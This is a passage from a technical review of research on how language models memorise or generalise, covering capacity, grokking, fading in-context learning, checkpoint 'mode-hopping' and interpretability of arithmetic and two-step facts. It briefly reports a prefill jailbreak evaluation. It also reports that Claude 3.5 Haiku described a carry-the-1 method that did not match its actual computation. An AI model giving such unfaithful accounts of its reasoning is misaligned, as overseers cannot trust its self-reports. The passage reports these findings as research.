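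*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. The number of bits a model has stored is the total information in the dataset minus the bits still needed to encode the dataset using the model.

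As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore store roughly 5,100 of these strings. Doubling the bits per weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not add storage capacity.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text with duplicates removed. Models trained on small datasets memorised them. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples, which leads to generalisation. Models trained on large datasets completed unseen passages word for word about as often as passages from their training data, so ordinary prediction could account for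 the exact matches.

A network doesn't always have to fill its memory before it generalises. Many of Song and Ye's small networks generalised immediately, with capacity to spare. Capacity limits what a network can memorise, but a general circuit can develop before the network reaches that limit if the circuit is quicker to learn or more efficient.

The 3.6-bit figure also depends on the experiment. Song and Ye measured about 0.785 bits per parameter in their networks. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits for invented biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A model may therefore store much less than it has room for if most facts appear only a few times in its training data.

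Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that storage grows in proportion to size in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 repetitions of each, and searched for the narrowest network that could learn them all. The number of facts a network could learn grew exponentially with its width. But each network also had a table containing a separate list of numbers for every entity, which grew with the number of facts, so the result doesn't mean that a fixed number of weights can store exponentially more information.

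Their tests with patterned facts give more direct evidence of whether training favours memorising or general circuits. In some datasets, each fact also held in reverse, as when two towns are twinned. In others, two facts together implied a third. A network of a given size could learn more facts with either pattern than without one, which suggests that the networks learned to use the pattern instead of storing every fact separately.

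### Large models and a single pass through the data

Large language models are far too small to store most of their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token.

The average includes a lot of repetition. A request for directions from the station to the hospital may occur ten thousand times, but a network needs to store the route only once. The space needed depends on the number of distinct journeys, while the benefit of storing each one depends on how often it comes up. A model with little capacity can therefore still lower its loss by storing the most common cases. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises consistent evidence that repetition increases memorisation and that larger models need fewer repetitions. Some of the passages that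 Pythia models can reproduce appeared no more than five times in training, according to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026).

Models also have to memorise some information because no general rule produces it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models on facts that reasoning can't supply, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Larger models recalled more of these facts, but newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size. By contrast, reasoning and similar skills have been fitting into ever smaller models. We would expect this if models have to store facts one by one but can learn skills as compact procedures. But better collections of heuristics could produce the same trend, so it doesn't show that the skills come from general circuits.

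The long delay in grokking is harder to apply to language models because it depends on repeating the same examples after the network has learned them. Language models usually train on each example about once, so a general circuit lowers the prediction loss as soon as it starts to work, and training can strengthen it even without weight decay.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, found delayed improvements in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped training passages by when the model's loss on them became low and stable, and matched each group with similar test questions. Accuracy on the questions often rose much later, with longer delays for harder material. But they count a passage as memorised whenever its loss is low, even if the model hasn't reached it in training. A model can't have memorised a passage it hasn't seen, so this isn't the switch from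 a memorising to a general circuit that Varma and colleagues describe. The delay may instead reflect skills that become good enough to predict text before they are good enough to answer questions.

Language modelling also doesn't offer the clear choice between two kinds of circuit that modular addition does. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation relies on a gap between one group of circuits that is learned quickly but is inefficient and another that is learned slowly but is efficient. A language model can learn many circuits in between. For example, a model that answers questions about routes through a town could store the leg from the station to the market square, which takes much less to implement than a full map search. Enough variety in the training data rules out storing a separate answer for every journey, but the model may still learn a set of reusable legs instead of a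 general search.

The same comparison applies to goal-directed computation. A circuit that plans probably needs far more of the network's resources than one that adds hours on a clock, however many situations it handles. Training would therefore have to include many more distinct situations before planning used fewer resources than storing responses. None of these experiments estimates how many situations that would take for a language model.

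## Whether a general method survives further training

Ungrokking shows that a network can lose a general procedure when its training data shrink. A network can also lose one when the data stay the same and the procedure still gives the right answers. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can appear and then fade over a long training run.

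### In-context learning that fades

In one experiment, researchers trained transformers to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 drawings of each. Every input contained eight drawings with their labels, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could solve the task by finding a match and copying its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead solve the task by storing the labels in its weights.

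To test whether a network was copying labels from its context, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each input. Stored labels are useless on this test, so only a network that uses the context can beat guessing. Accuracy rose and later fell, while training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had earlier used the same settings and seen no decline, but they trained for only 500,000 steps, compared with 50 million for most of Singh and colleagues' networks, and stopped before in-context learning had peaked.

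Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect. In-context learning faded more slowly when there were more classes, or when some characters were moderately more common than others, but it never appeared when a few characters made up nearly all the data. Ordinary text has a large vocabulary and uses some words more often than others, which may be why nobody had reported in-context learning fading in a large language model.

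Penalising large weights stopped the fading for as long as the experiments ran, as the grokking results would suggest. Singh and colleagues describe the fading as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking.

They also found signs that the two methods compete for capacity in the network. In-context learning lasted longer in wider networks. Extra width did not consistently help networks that could solve their task only by copying, so the likely benefit was less interference from stored labels. They suggested that training prefers stored labels because attention rarely settles completely on one position, so copying a label would always leave a little uncertainty that storing it avoids.

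### Language models and unfamiliar words

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, looked for similar changes across checkpoints of BERT models, which are language models that learn by filling in missing words. In "the gluck is wug", a reader can tell from position alone that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. To test whether the models could do the same, the researchers replaced the two words with random vectors. They then used a simple classifier, trained on ordinary sentences, to read each word's part of speech from the model's internal activations.

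Accuracy on the random words rose sharply early in training and then dropped to chance. It declined similarly in Pythia-1.4B, which, like most current language models, predicts the next token. In sentences such as "the happy is dog", later BERT checkpoints increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective, its usual role, even though it was in a noun's position.

The drop to chance may exaggerate what the models lost. Anand and colleagues trained a new classifier for each checkpoint, always on real words. As a model stores more information about each word, the classifier can rely on that information and fail on words that lack it, even if the model still computes their roles from context.

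The two abilities separated more cleanly in small networks trained on an artificial language. These networks often kept using context for familiar words after losing the ability to do so for new ones. A penalty on large weights did not prevent this loss, but resetting all the stored word vectors every 1,000 steps did, because the network could never depend on them. The resets also stopped the network from remembering anything about particular words.

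Resetting the vectors only during the first part of training produced networks that both stored the roles of common words and used context for rare or new ones. A general method can therefore survive later opportunities to memorise if training has first made the network rely on it.

### The method that takes over

The 2023 experiments did not show why in-context learning appears at all if it later disappears, or exactly what replaces it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a transformer with two layers, each made up of eight attention heads. They rotated and flipped the drawings to create more characters and trained the network on 12,800 classes. Each input had a query and two labelled characters, one of which always matched the query.

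Suppose that character X has the label 24 throughout training and character Y has the label 25. Four tests, each with X as the query, help to distinguish the methods:

| Test | What the context contains | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | X and Y, relabelled 0 and 1 | Only a network that copies from the context can beat guessing |
| In-weights learning | Neither X nor the label 24 | Only a network that recalls the label unaided can succeed |
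| Context-constrained in-weights learning | The label 24, attached to a character other than X | A network can succeed by recalling which of the labels present belongs to X |
| Flip | X labelled 25 and Y labelled 24 | Copying gives 25, and recall gives 24 |

In-context learning appeared first and determined the network's answers on the flip test. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use both copying and recall, and it gradually came to rely on recall. By the end, it chose the correct label 98.7% of the time on the third test, where guessing between the two labels in the context would give 50%. But when the correct label was missing from the context, accuracy was only 0.08%, compared with about 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels.

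The method that prevails therefore relies only partly on memory. The network has stored which label goes with which character, but it can use this knowledge only to choose among labels that appear in the context. Similarly, someone may be unable to name the hospital's street but pick it out at once from a list of two. Unlike copying, the network's method can't handle new labels.

Both methods use the same second layer, whose heads find the right label in the context and copy it to the output, but they differ in the first layer. During in-context learning, some first-layer heads pass information from each drawing to the label that follows, so the second layer can look for the label whose drawing resembles the query. Later, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe these heads learn to turn each label into a typical picture of its character, but could not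 verify this directly.

To locate the change, they put the second layer from the final checkpoint into earlier checkpoints. Behaviour stayed much the same, except in checkpoints from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, behaviour stopped changing from then on.

The shared layer helps to explain why in-context learning appears. On data that only copying could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly once Singh and colleagues gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run. In-context learning thus developed more easily when the slower method also worked, because the slower method contributed to half of the circuit that in-context learning uses. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". The slower method did not depend on copying in the same way, since it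 developed about as usual when they blocked copying.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows what decides the final outcome:

loss = (*E*₁ + μ) × *E*₂ + α*C*

Here *E*₁ is the error of the copying circuit and *E*₂ is the error of the recall circuit. *C* is a penalty that grows when the network maintains both first-layer roles at once, and α sets its strength. μ is the error that copying can never remove. If μ is zero, eliminating either *E*₁ or *E*₂ brings the first part of the loss to zero, so the circuit that forms faster persists. If μ is above zero, only eliminating *E*₂ brings that part to zero. In simulations with μ set to 0.1, the copying circuit formed quickly, then disappeared as the slower recall circuit developed.

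Singh and colleagues used the model to find a way to make copying last. In the original data, the matching character in the context could be a different drawing from the query, so copying had to recognise the same character in two forms, whereas a character's stored label never varied. When they made the two drawings identical, in-context learning appeared and stayed. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network like those from 2023.

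This result fits the earlier argument that shortcuts grow where a longer calculation makes errors. Copying was good enough to solve the original task, but recall had a slightly lower loss, so it replaced copying over a long training run.

The outcome may be less clear-cut in ordinary transformers, which have further processing steps between their attention layers. When Singh and colleagues added these steps and used five drawings per character instead of 20, in-context learning faded and then returned.

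### One solution learned in stages

A general method may fade even without competing circuits. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) applied kernel regression to the linear regression task, the hidden-rule task that Wurgaft and colleagues also used. Kernel regression learns only how to combine a fixed set of features, so it cannot build new circuits. It still generalised to new rules at first, then began to memorise the training rules.

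They explain this by writing the memorising solution as a sum of terms. The simplest term depends on the average of the training rules, and the next terms adjust this average to fit the examples in the prompt. Together, these early terms approximate the general method. More complicated terms depend on finer statistics of the training set and pull each prediction towards the nearest training rule. Kernel regression learns the simple terms first, so it generalises while it has only partly learned the memorising solution. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the same change to a trade-off between two separate predictors, whereas in this explanation a single solution gradually becomes more detailed.

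The theory predicts that memorising will start later if the training rules lack those finer statistics. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 rules. They varied the rules' kurtosis, which measures how much a distribution's tails differ from a bell curve's. With ordinary random rules, the transformers generalised and then began to memorise. Reducing the relevant statistic to 30% of its usual size delayed memorising, and removing it kept the transformers close to the general method throughout training.

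Task diversity therefore depends on more than the number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed features on just four rules, chosen so that they averaged zero and spread equally in every direction. The network handled new rules almost perfectly and had not memorised the four after a billion examples, although the theory implies that it eventually would.

The transformer experiment supports the predicted order of learning but does not rule out separate circuits in the transformers. The theory covers only linear regression. In the character task, swapping layers between checkpoints provides good evidence that one part of the network changed its role. Each account may be right about its own task.

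### Memorising and generalising together

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, measured generalisation and memorisation in the same training run. They invented a language with 60 words, ten in each of six categories, and a fixed order for the categories, except that one could come either first or last. A six-word sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60, or about 35.4 bits, to encode if all 60 words are treated as equally likely at each position. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but has memorised no particular sentence needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10, or about 20.9 bits. A model that needs fewer bits than that for sentences from its training data must have memorised something about them.

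In both networks, loss on familiar and unseen sentences at first fell together towards the grammar's figure of 20.9 bits. The one-layer network then stayed near that figure for a million steps, while the four-layer network's loss fell steadily on familiar sentences and rose greatly on unseen ones. Extra capacity therefore did not preserve the general solution when training repeated a fixed set of sentences for long enough.

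Wang and colleagues contrast this with Morris and colleagues' proposal that models start to generalise once their memory is full. The two findings may be compatible, because Morris and colleagues varied dataset size, while Wang and colleagues followed individual networks over time.

Language models are trained on much more varied text with less repetition, and their memorisation and general learning seem to start together. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* follows passages that Pythia models eventually learned to reproduce word for word. By training step 10,000, the one-billion-parameter model could predict more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised continuations. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time.

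Memorised text can fade too. When a passage occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other text tended to undo the model's memorisation of it, and repeating the passage restored it. On average, this interference did not affect passages memorised from five or fewer occurrences. It was also weaker in larger models. These results cover only word-for-word memorisation in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they suggest that further training can erode stored answers as well as general methods.

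### Sudden switches in language models

If training strengthens and weakens both kinds of computation, the balance between them could shift repeatedly. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked this balance in OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. The developers of both model families have released the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. The checkpoints they tested all came from the main stage of training, which used randomly shuffled text.

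Each of their six tests tempts the model with an easy pattern:

| Test | Example | Answer from the pattern | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Reviews with reversed labels, then a new favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems whose answers are all 83, then one that breaks the run | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
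| Plausible answers | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball | The ball costs $0.10 | The ball costs $0.05 |
| Linked facts | About 100 ordinary facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about that person's doctor | No single answer | The name of the doctor |

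In the first five tests, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, so a badly formatted reply could not affect the result.

On the successive-answers test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar jumps occurred on the other tests and in the Apertus models. When given the facts about Adolf Hitler, the same OLMo3 model identified him about 90% of the time at every checkpoint from 2 trillion tokens onward. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Wen and colleagues call these jumps "mode-hopping".

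They checked several ordinary explanations:

- **Noisy tests.** Scores on ten common datasets, including mathematical word problems, stayed stable across the same checkpoints.
- **An all-or-nothing measure.** Accuracy can jump when the underlying probabilities change smoothly, but the probabilities jumped as well.
- **Unstable training steps.** One extra step barely changed the answers, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not remove it.

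The last check rules out jitter from one step to the next, but not a drift over the many steps between two checkpoints.

The model's subtraction circuits may also have been intact when its accuracy was 0%. Suppose its arithmetic circuits add 5 to the logit of the right answer, and its pattern-matching circuits add 3 to the logit of the next number in the series. Between those two answers, the right one has a probability of 0.88. If the two contributions swap, that probability falls to 0.12, although the arithmetic circuits still work. The return to almost exactly the same accuracy within 20 billion tokens makes a shift in the balance between the circuits seem more likely than the loss and rebuilding of one.

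The same could happen to planning, so a test could suggest that the model plans at one checkpoint but not at a slightly later one.

### What might cause the switching

Wen and colleagues conjecture that models switch because general circuits compete for limited capacity with shallow circuits that formed early in training, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which ones prevail. The effect of model size fits this conjecture. Throughout training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model stayed near 0% on a letter-counting test with repeated answers, and it nearly always gave the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem. The 32-billion-parameter model gave general answers more often, but it still switched, mainly on harder problems.

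But Wen and colleagues did not identify the circuits or measure how much of the model's capacity they use. The larger models had also used more computation for the same number of tokens, and their advantage disappeared when Wen and colleagues compared models at equal training computation. Circuits could also compete for control of the output even when the model has enough capacity for all of them, which would explain the quick recoveries more easily.

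The general method seems to compete with each tempting pattern separately, rather than the whole model switching between a general mode and a pattern-matching mode. On flipped answers, the correlation across checkpoints between scores on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43, and the correlation between judging sentiment and identifying topics was close to zero. Scores on reworded versions of the same reviews, however, rose and fell together. The correlations were higher in larger models, so their general methods may be shared across more tasks.

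Wen and colleagues also checked whether checkpoints with simpler internal activity gave more general answers, and found no consistent relationship. The same measure could give opposite results in different layers, and checkpoints that generalised well could score either high or low. The measures are crude, but the results don't support the idea that general solutions are always simpler.

The evidence that training text affects the switching is more direct. Wen and colleagues further trained an intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model on three selections of text. One was random. Another came from parts of the original run that had pushed the model towards the pattern on the test of successive answers, and the third from parts that had pushed it towards the general answer. The model kept switching when trained on random text, but with each of the other selections it settled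 into the behaviour the text was chosen to produce. This preliminary experiment on a single test shows that the choice of text can keep the model using a general method. It can't show whether capacity causes the switching, because the model was the same size each time.

A checkpoint's state can also affect the results of later training. Wen and colleagues chose two OLMo3 checkpoints, one that did well on their tests after 4.5 trillion tokens and one that did badly after 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 29.8% for the later one. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful reply for the model to continue, compared with 21% for the later one.

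The earlier checkpoint also did better than the checkpoints from the end of the main training stage and the stage after it. Further training improved performance on problems like those in the mathematics data, but not on GPQA. Wen and colleagues compared only a few checkpoints from one model, and picked the first two for their extreme scores. But simple tests of pattern-matching predicted performance on very different tasks after more training, which would be unlikely if the switches were only a quirk of the prompts.

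## What has been found inside language models

Researchers examine the internals of trained models to find which circuits produce the answers on tasks where a model could either recall a stored answer or work it out. Most of this research concerns small sums and facts that take two steps to infer.

### How researchers identify a circuit

A model's activations are the numbers that its components produce as it processes a prompt. Activation patching tests which activations affect the answer by replacing some of them and checking whether the answer changes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) applied this method to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They recorded the model's activations on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", then ran the model on the subtraction with one component's output replaced by its recorded output from the addition. If this shifts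 probability from 158 towards 38, that component carries information the answer depends on.

Repeating the swap for each component and each position in the prompt produces a candidate circuit. To check it, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over many arithmetic prompts. This removes any information about the particular sum. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness:

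*F* = (*NL*(circuit) − *NL*(nothing)) / (*NL*(whole model) − *NL*(nothing))

*NL* is the logit of the right answer as a fraction of the highest logit, and "nothing" means that every component gives its average output. If the right answer's logit is 40% of the highest with nothing intact, 97.6% with only the circuit intact and 100% in the whole model, the faithfulness is (0.976 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.96. The circuits found for the four basic operations in Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.96 on average.

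### Arithmetic from many small rules

In these circuits, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position of the prompt. The MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each position separately, then compute the answer. A simple classifier could read the answer from the activations at the final position only in roughly the second half of the network.

An MLP has thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in its input and raises or lowers the logits of particular tokens. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to do its arithmetic. Many follow recognisable rules. One activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range.

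No single one of these rules can identify 158, but several together can. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, a second does the same for numbers from 140 to 165, and a third for numbers that end in 8. The logit of 158 rises by 3, while those of 148, 160 and 168 rise by only 2.

Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the most important neurons followed at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum, as we would expect if the rules back one another up.

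Slightly more neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause its mistakes. On average, though, the neurons supported the right answer less strongly for the sums it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, starting from the first checkpoint that was good at arithmetic. The neurons that remained at the end of training already accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' effect at earlier checkpoints. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. They found no sign that the rules had displaced an earlier method, or that a more general method was replacing the rules as happens in grokking. But their first checkpoint came 23,000 steps into training, so the study can't show how the ability first formed.

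*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* concludes that the language models it examines do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by memorising sums or running a robust algorithm. This leaves part of the calculation unexplained. A neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if the model has already combined the two numbers into at least a rough estimate of the result.

### Numbers as positions on a clock

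Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer an account of that earlier step. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The first two were also among Nikankin and colleagues' models. In all three, the activations for a number *a* closely fit a combination of

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

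The model thus represents a number by its size and its position on four circles. The circle with *T* = 10 repeats every ten numbers, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. If size is plotted as an additional dimension, each circle becomes a helix.

To add two numbers, the model can add their angles, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. The sum 36 + 59 works out like this:

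| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| *T* = 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| *T* = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| *T* = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The largest circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle for odd and even numbers, 95 is directly opposite 94 and 96.

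Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this representation by replacing the real activations for one of the numbers with the fitted helix. In GPT-J, patching in the real activations raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.3. The helix raised it by up to 7.2, compared with 3.1 for a fit that used only powers of the number. Removing the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations altogether.

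They also traced the stages of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

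The method is also far from exact, since GPT-J gets only 80.5% of these sums right. The helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method may be one of several that models use together.

The two accounts of arithmetic conflict less than they seem to. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of important neurons in GPT-J rises and falls with the same four periods. A neuron that is most active when a sum ends in 5 fits one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and its activity also depends on the position on the circle with *T* = 10. The remaining disagreement is whether one calculation supplies all of these neurons. There is good evidence that GPT-J relies heavily on a shared representation of the sum, but Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of a more complicated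 mechanism.

Transformers can learn to add exactly when trained to do so. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer only on arithmetic and verified its whole addition algorithm, including rare cases. Models trained on general text seem to have learned a less orderly method of addition.

### Rough size and last digit

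In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that is easier to interpret. The substitute consists of 30 million features, components that tend to be active for one recognisable concept. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls the result a "replacement model". The researchers traced which features affected which others on a given prompt, then tested their findings by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

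On 36 + 59, the features form two paths that run at the same time:

1. **Rough size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The rough path doesn't need to be accurate, because any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

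The model has memorised that adding 6 and 9 gives a last digit of 5. There are only 100 pairs of digits, compared with 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so memorising last digits takes far less storage than memorising complete sums. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the paths they found.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ended at minute 45. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model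 predicted 1998.

The model can also use a stored result as an intermediate step. On "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

These findings are consistent with the view that general reasoning consists of many small heuristics working together. A stored entry gives one digit but, combined with the rough path, it helps answer hundreds of sums in contexts that have little in common. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how the model recognises that a reference or a table requires addition. That recognition is much of what makes the stored entry useful beyond written sums.

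### Comparing quantities

A model that has to say whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer could convert both to the same unit. Or it could rely on two cues: 110 is the larger number, and a metre is the larger unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations on Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

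They measured how close each comparison was by its margin:

margin = log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numbers, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the unit sizes. With base-10 logarithms and sizes in metres, the margin for 110 cm and 1.2 m is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04. The margin is negative because the second length is greater, and close to zero because the lengths are similar.

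Accuracy was high for large margins and fell sharply near zero. A slightly noisy conversion would also fail on close comparisons, but noise should cause errors in both directions, whereas the models' errors followed the cues. For the base version of Qwen3-4B on metric lengths, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences on close comparisons. A formula that used only which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit explained 76%.

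Sasaki and colleagues then located the parts of the activations that best matched each explanation. They replaced these parts with values from other prompts and checked whether the answer changed as the explanation predicted. Replacing the differences in number and unit changed the answer as predicted most often. Replacing the two converted quantities did so less often, but still more often than chance, so the models seem to represent the converted lengths to some extent. A model may use both the cues and a conversion, but Sasaki and colleagues do not rule out other explanations.

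### Facts that take two steps

The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" can also test whether a model works out an answer. The model could recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could associate Dallas directly with Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. The Dallas features also promoted Austin directly. To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The middle step therefore affects the answer, and the same mechanism works for a different state.

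*ADAG* (2026), which describes a way to automate this kind of analysis, reports that researchers have found very similar circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The route through the state therefore occurs in models from more than one company.

A single question can't show how often models take this shortcut. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes tests that exclude questions a model could answer by directly associating the first and last items. Performance fell by almost a factor of three. Models tended to form an internal representation of the middle item when they reasoned through both steps, but skipped it when they used a shortcut. Much of their apparent skill at two-step questions thus comes from remembered pairings, but some of it remains when those pairings are excluded.

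The survey also reports that models often fail because they identify the middle item too late. For example, a model might work out "Texas" only in layer 25, when the circuit that recalls state capitals is in layer 20. Information can't go back to an earlier layer, so the model may know both facts and still fail to connect them. In one experiment, copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the rest of the network corrected many of these errors.

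Storing the capitals again in later layers would avoid the problem, but this duplication would reduce the space a general procedure saves. The survey reports that the amount of training data a model needs to learn such chains grows exponentially with the number of steps, although starting with easier examples greatly reduces that amount. It also describes small transformers that first memorised the answers to two-step questions and later grokked the steps. They did so sooner when training included many combined facts for each basic one, but ordinary text often contains too few combined facts.

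Models seem to work in steps when the prompt supplies the facts, too. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four open models problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B)" and asked for the value of C. The models mainly processed the facts in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order held across 11 kinds of logical rule, even when the expression came before the facts in the prompt.

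Chen and colleagues analysed only problems that a model answered correctly both in their original form and with one fact changed to reverse the answer. The two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered both versions correctly on 35% to 40% of problems, while random guessing would do so on about 25%. Some of their analysed answers may therefore be lucky guesses. The evidence from the two Qwen3 models is stronger, especially when the facts came first, because they then answered both versions correctly on about 76% of problems.

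### Separating memorised from general computation

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorised from general computation throughout part of a model, rather than tracing one task at a time. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction, meaning a fixed pattern of changes to many weights at once.

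For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them stops the model from reproducing the exact words. But different passages depend on different directions, so when curvature is averaged over a large body of text, directions that matter for only one passage look nearly flat, and directions that many passages share have higher curvature. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 others averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 2 for all 1,000 averages 2.

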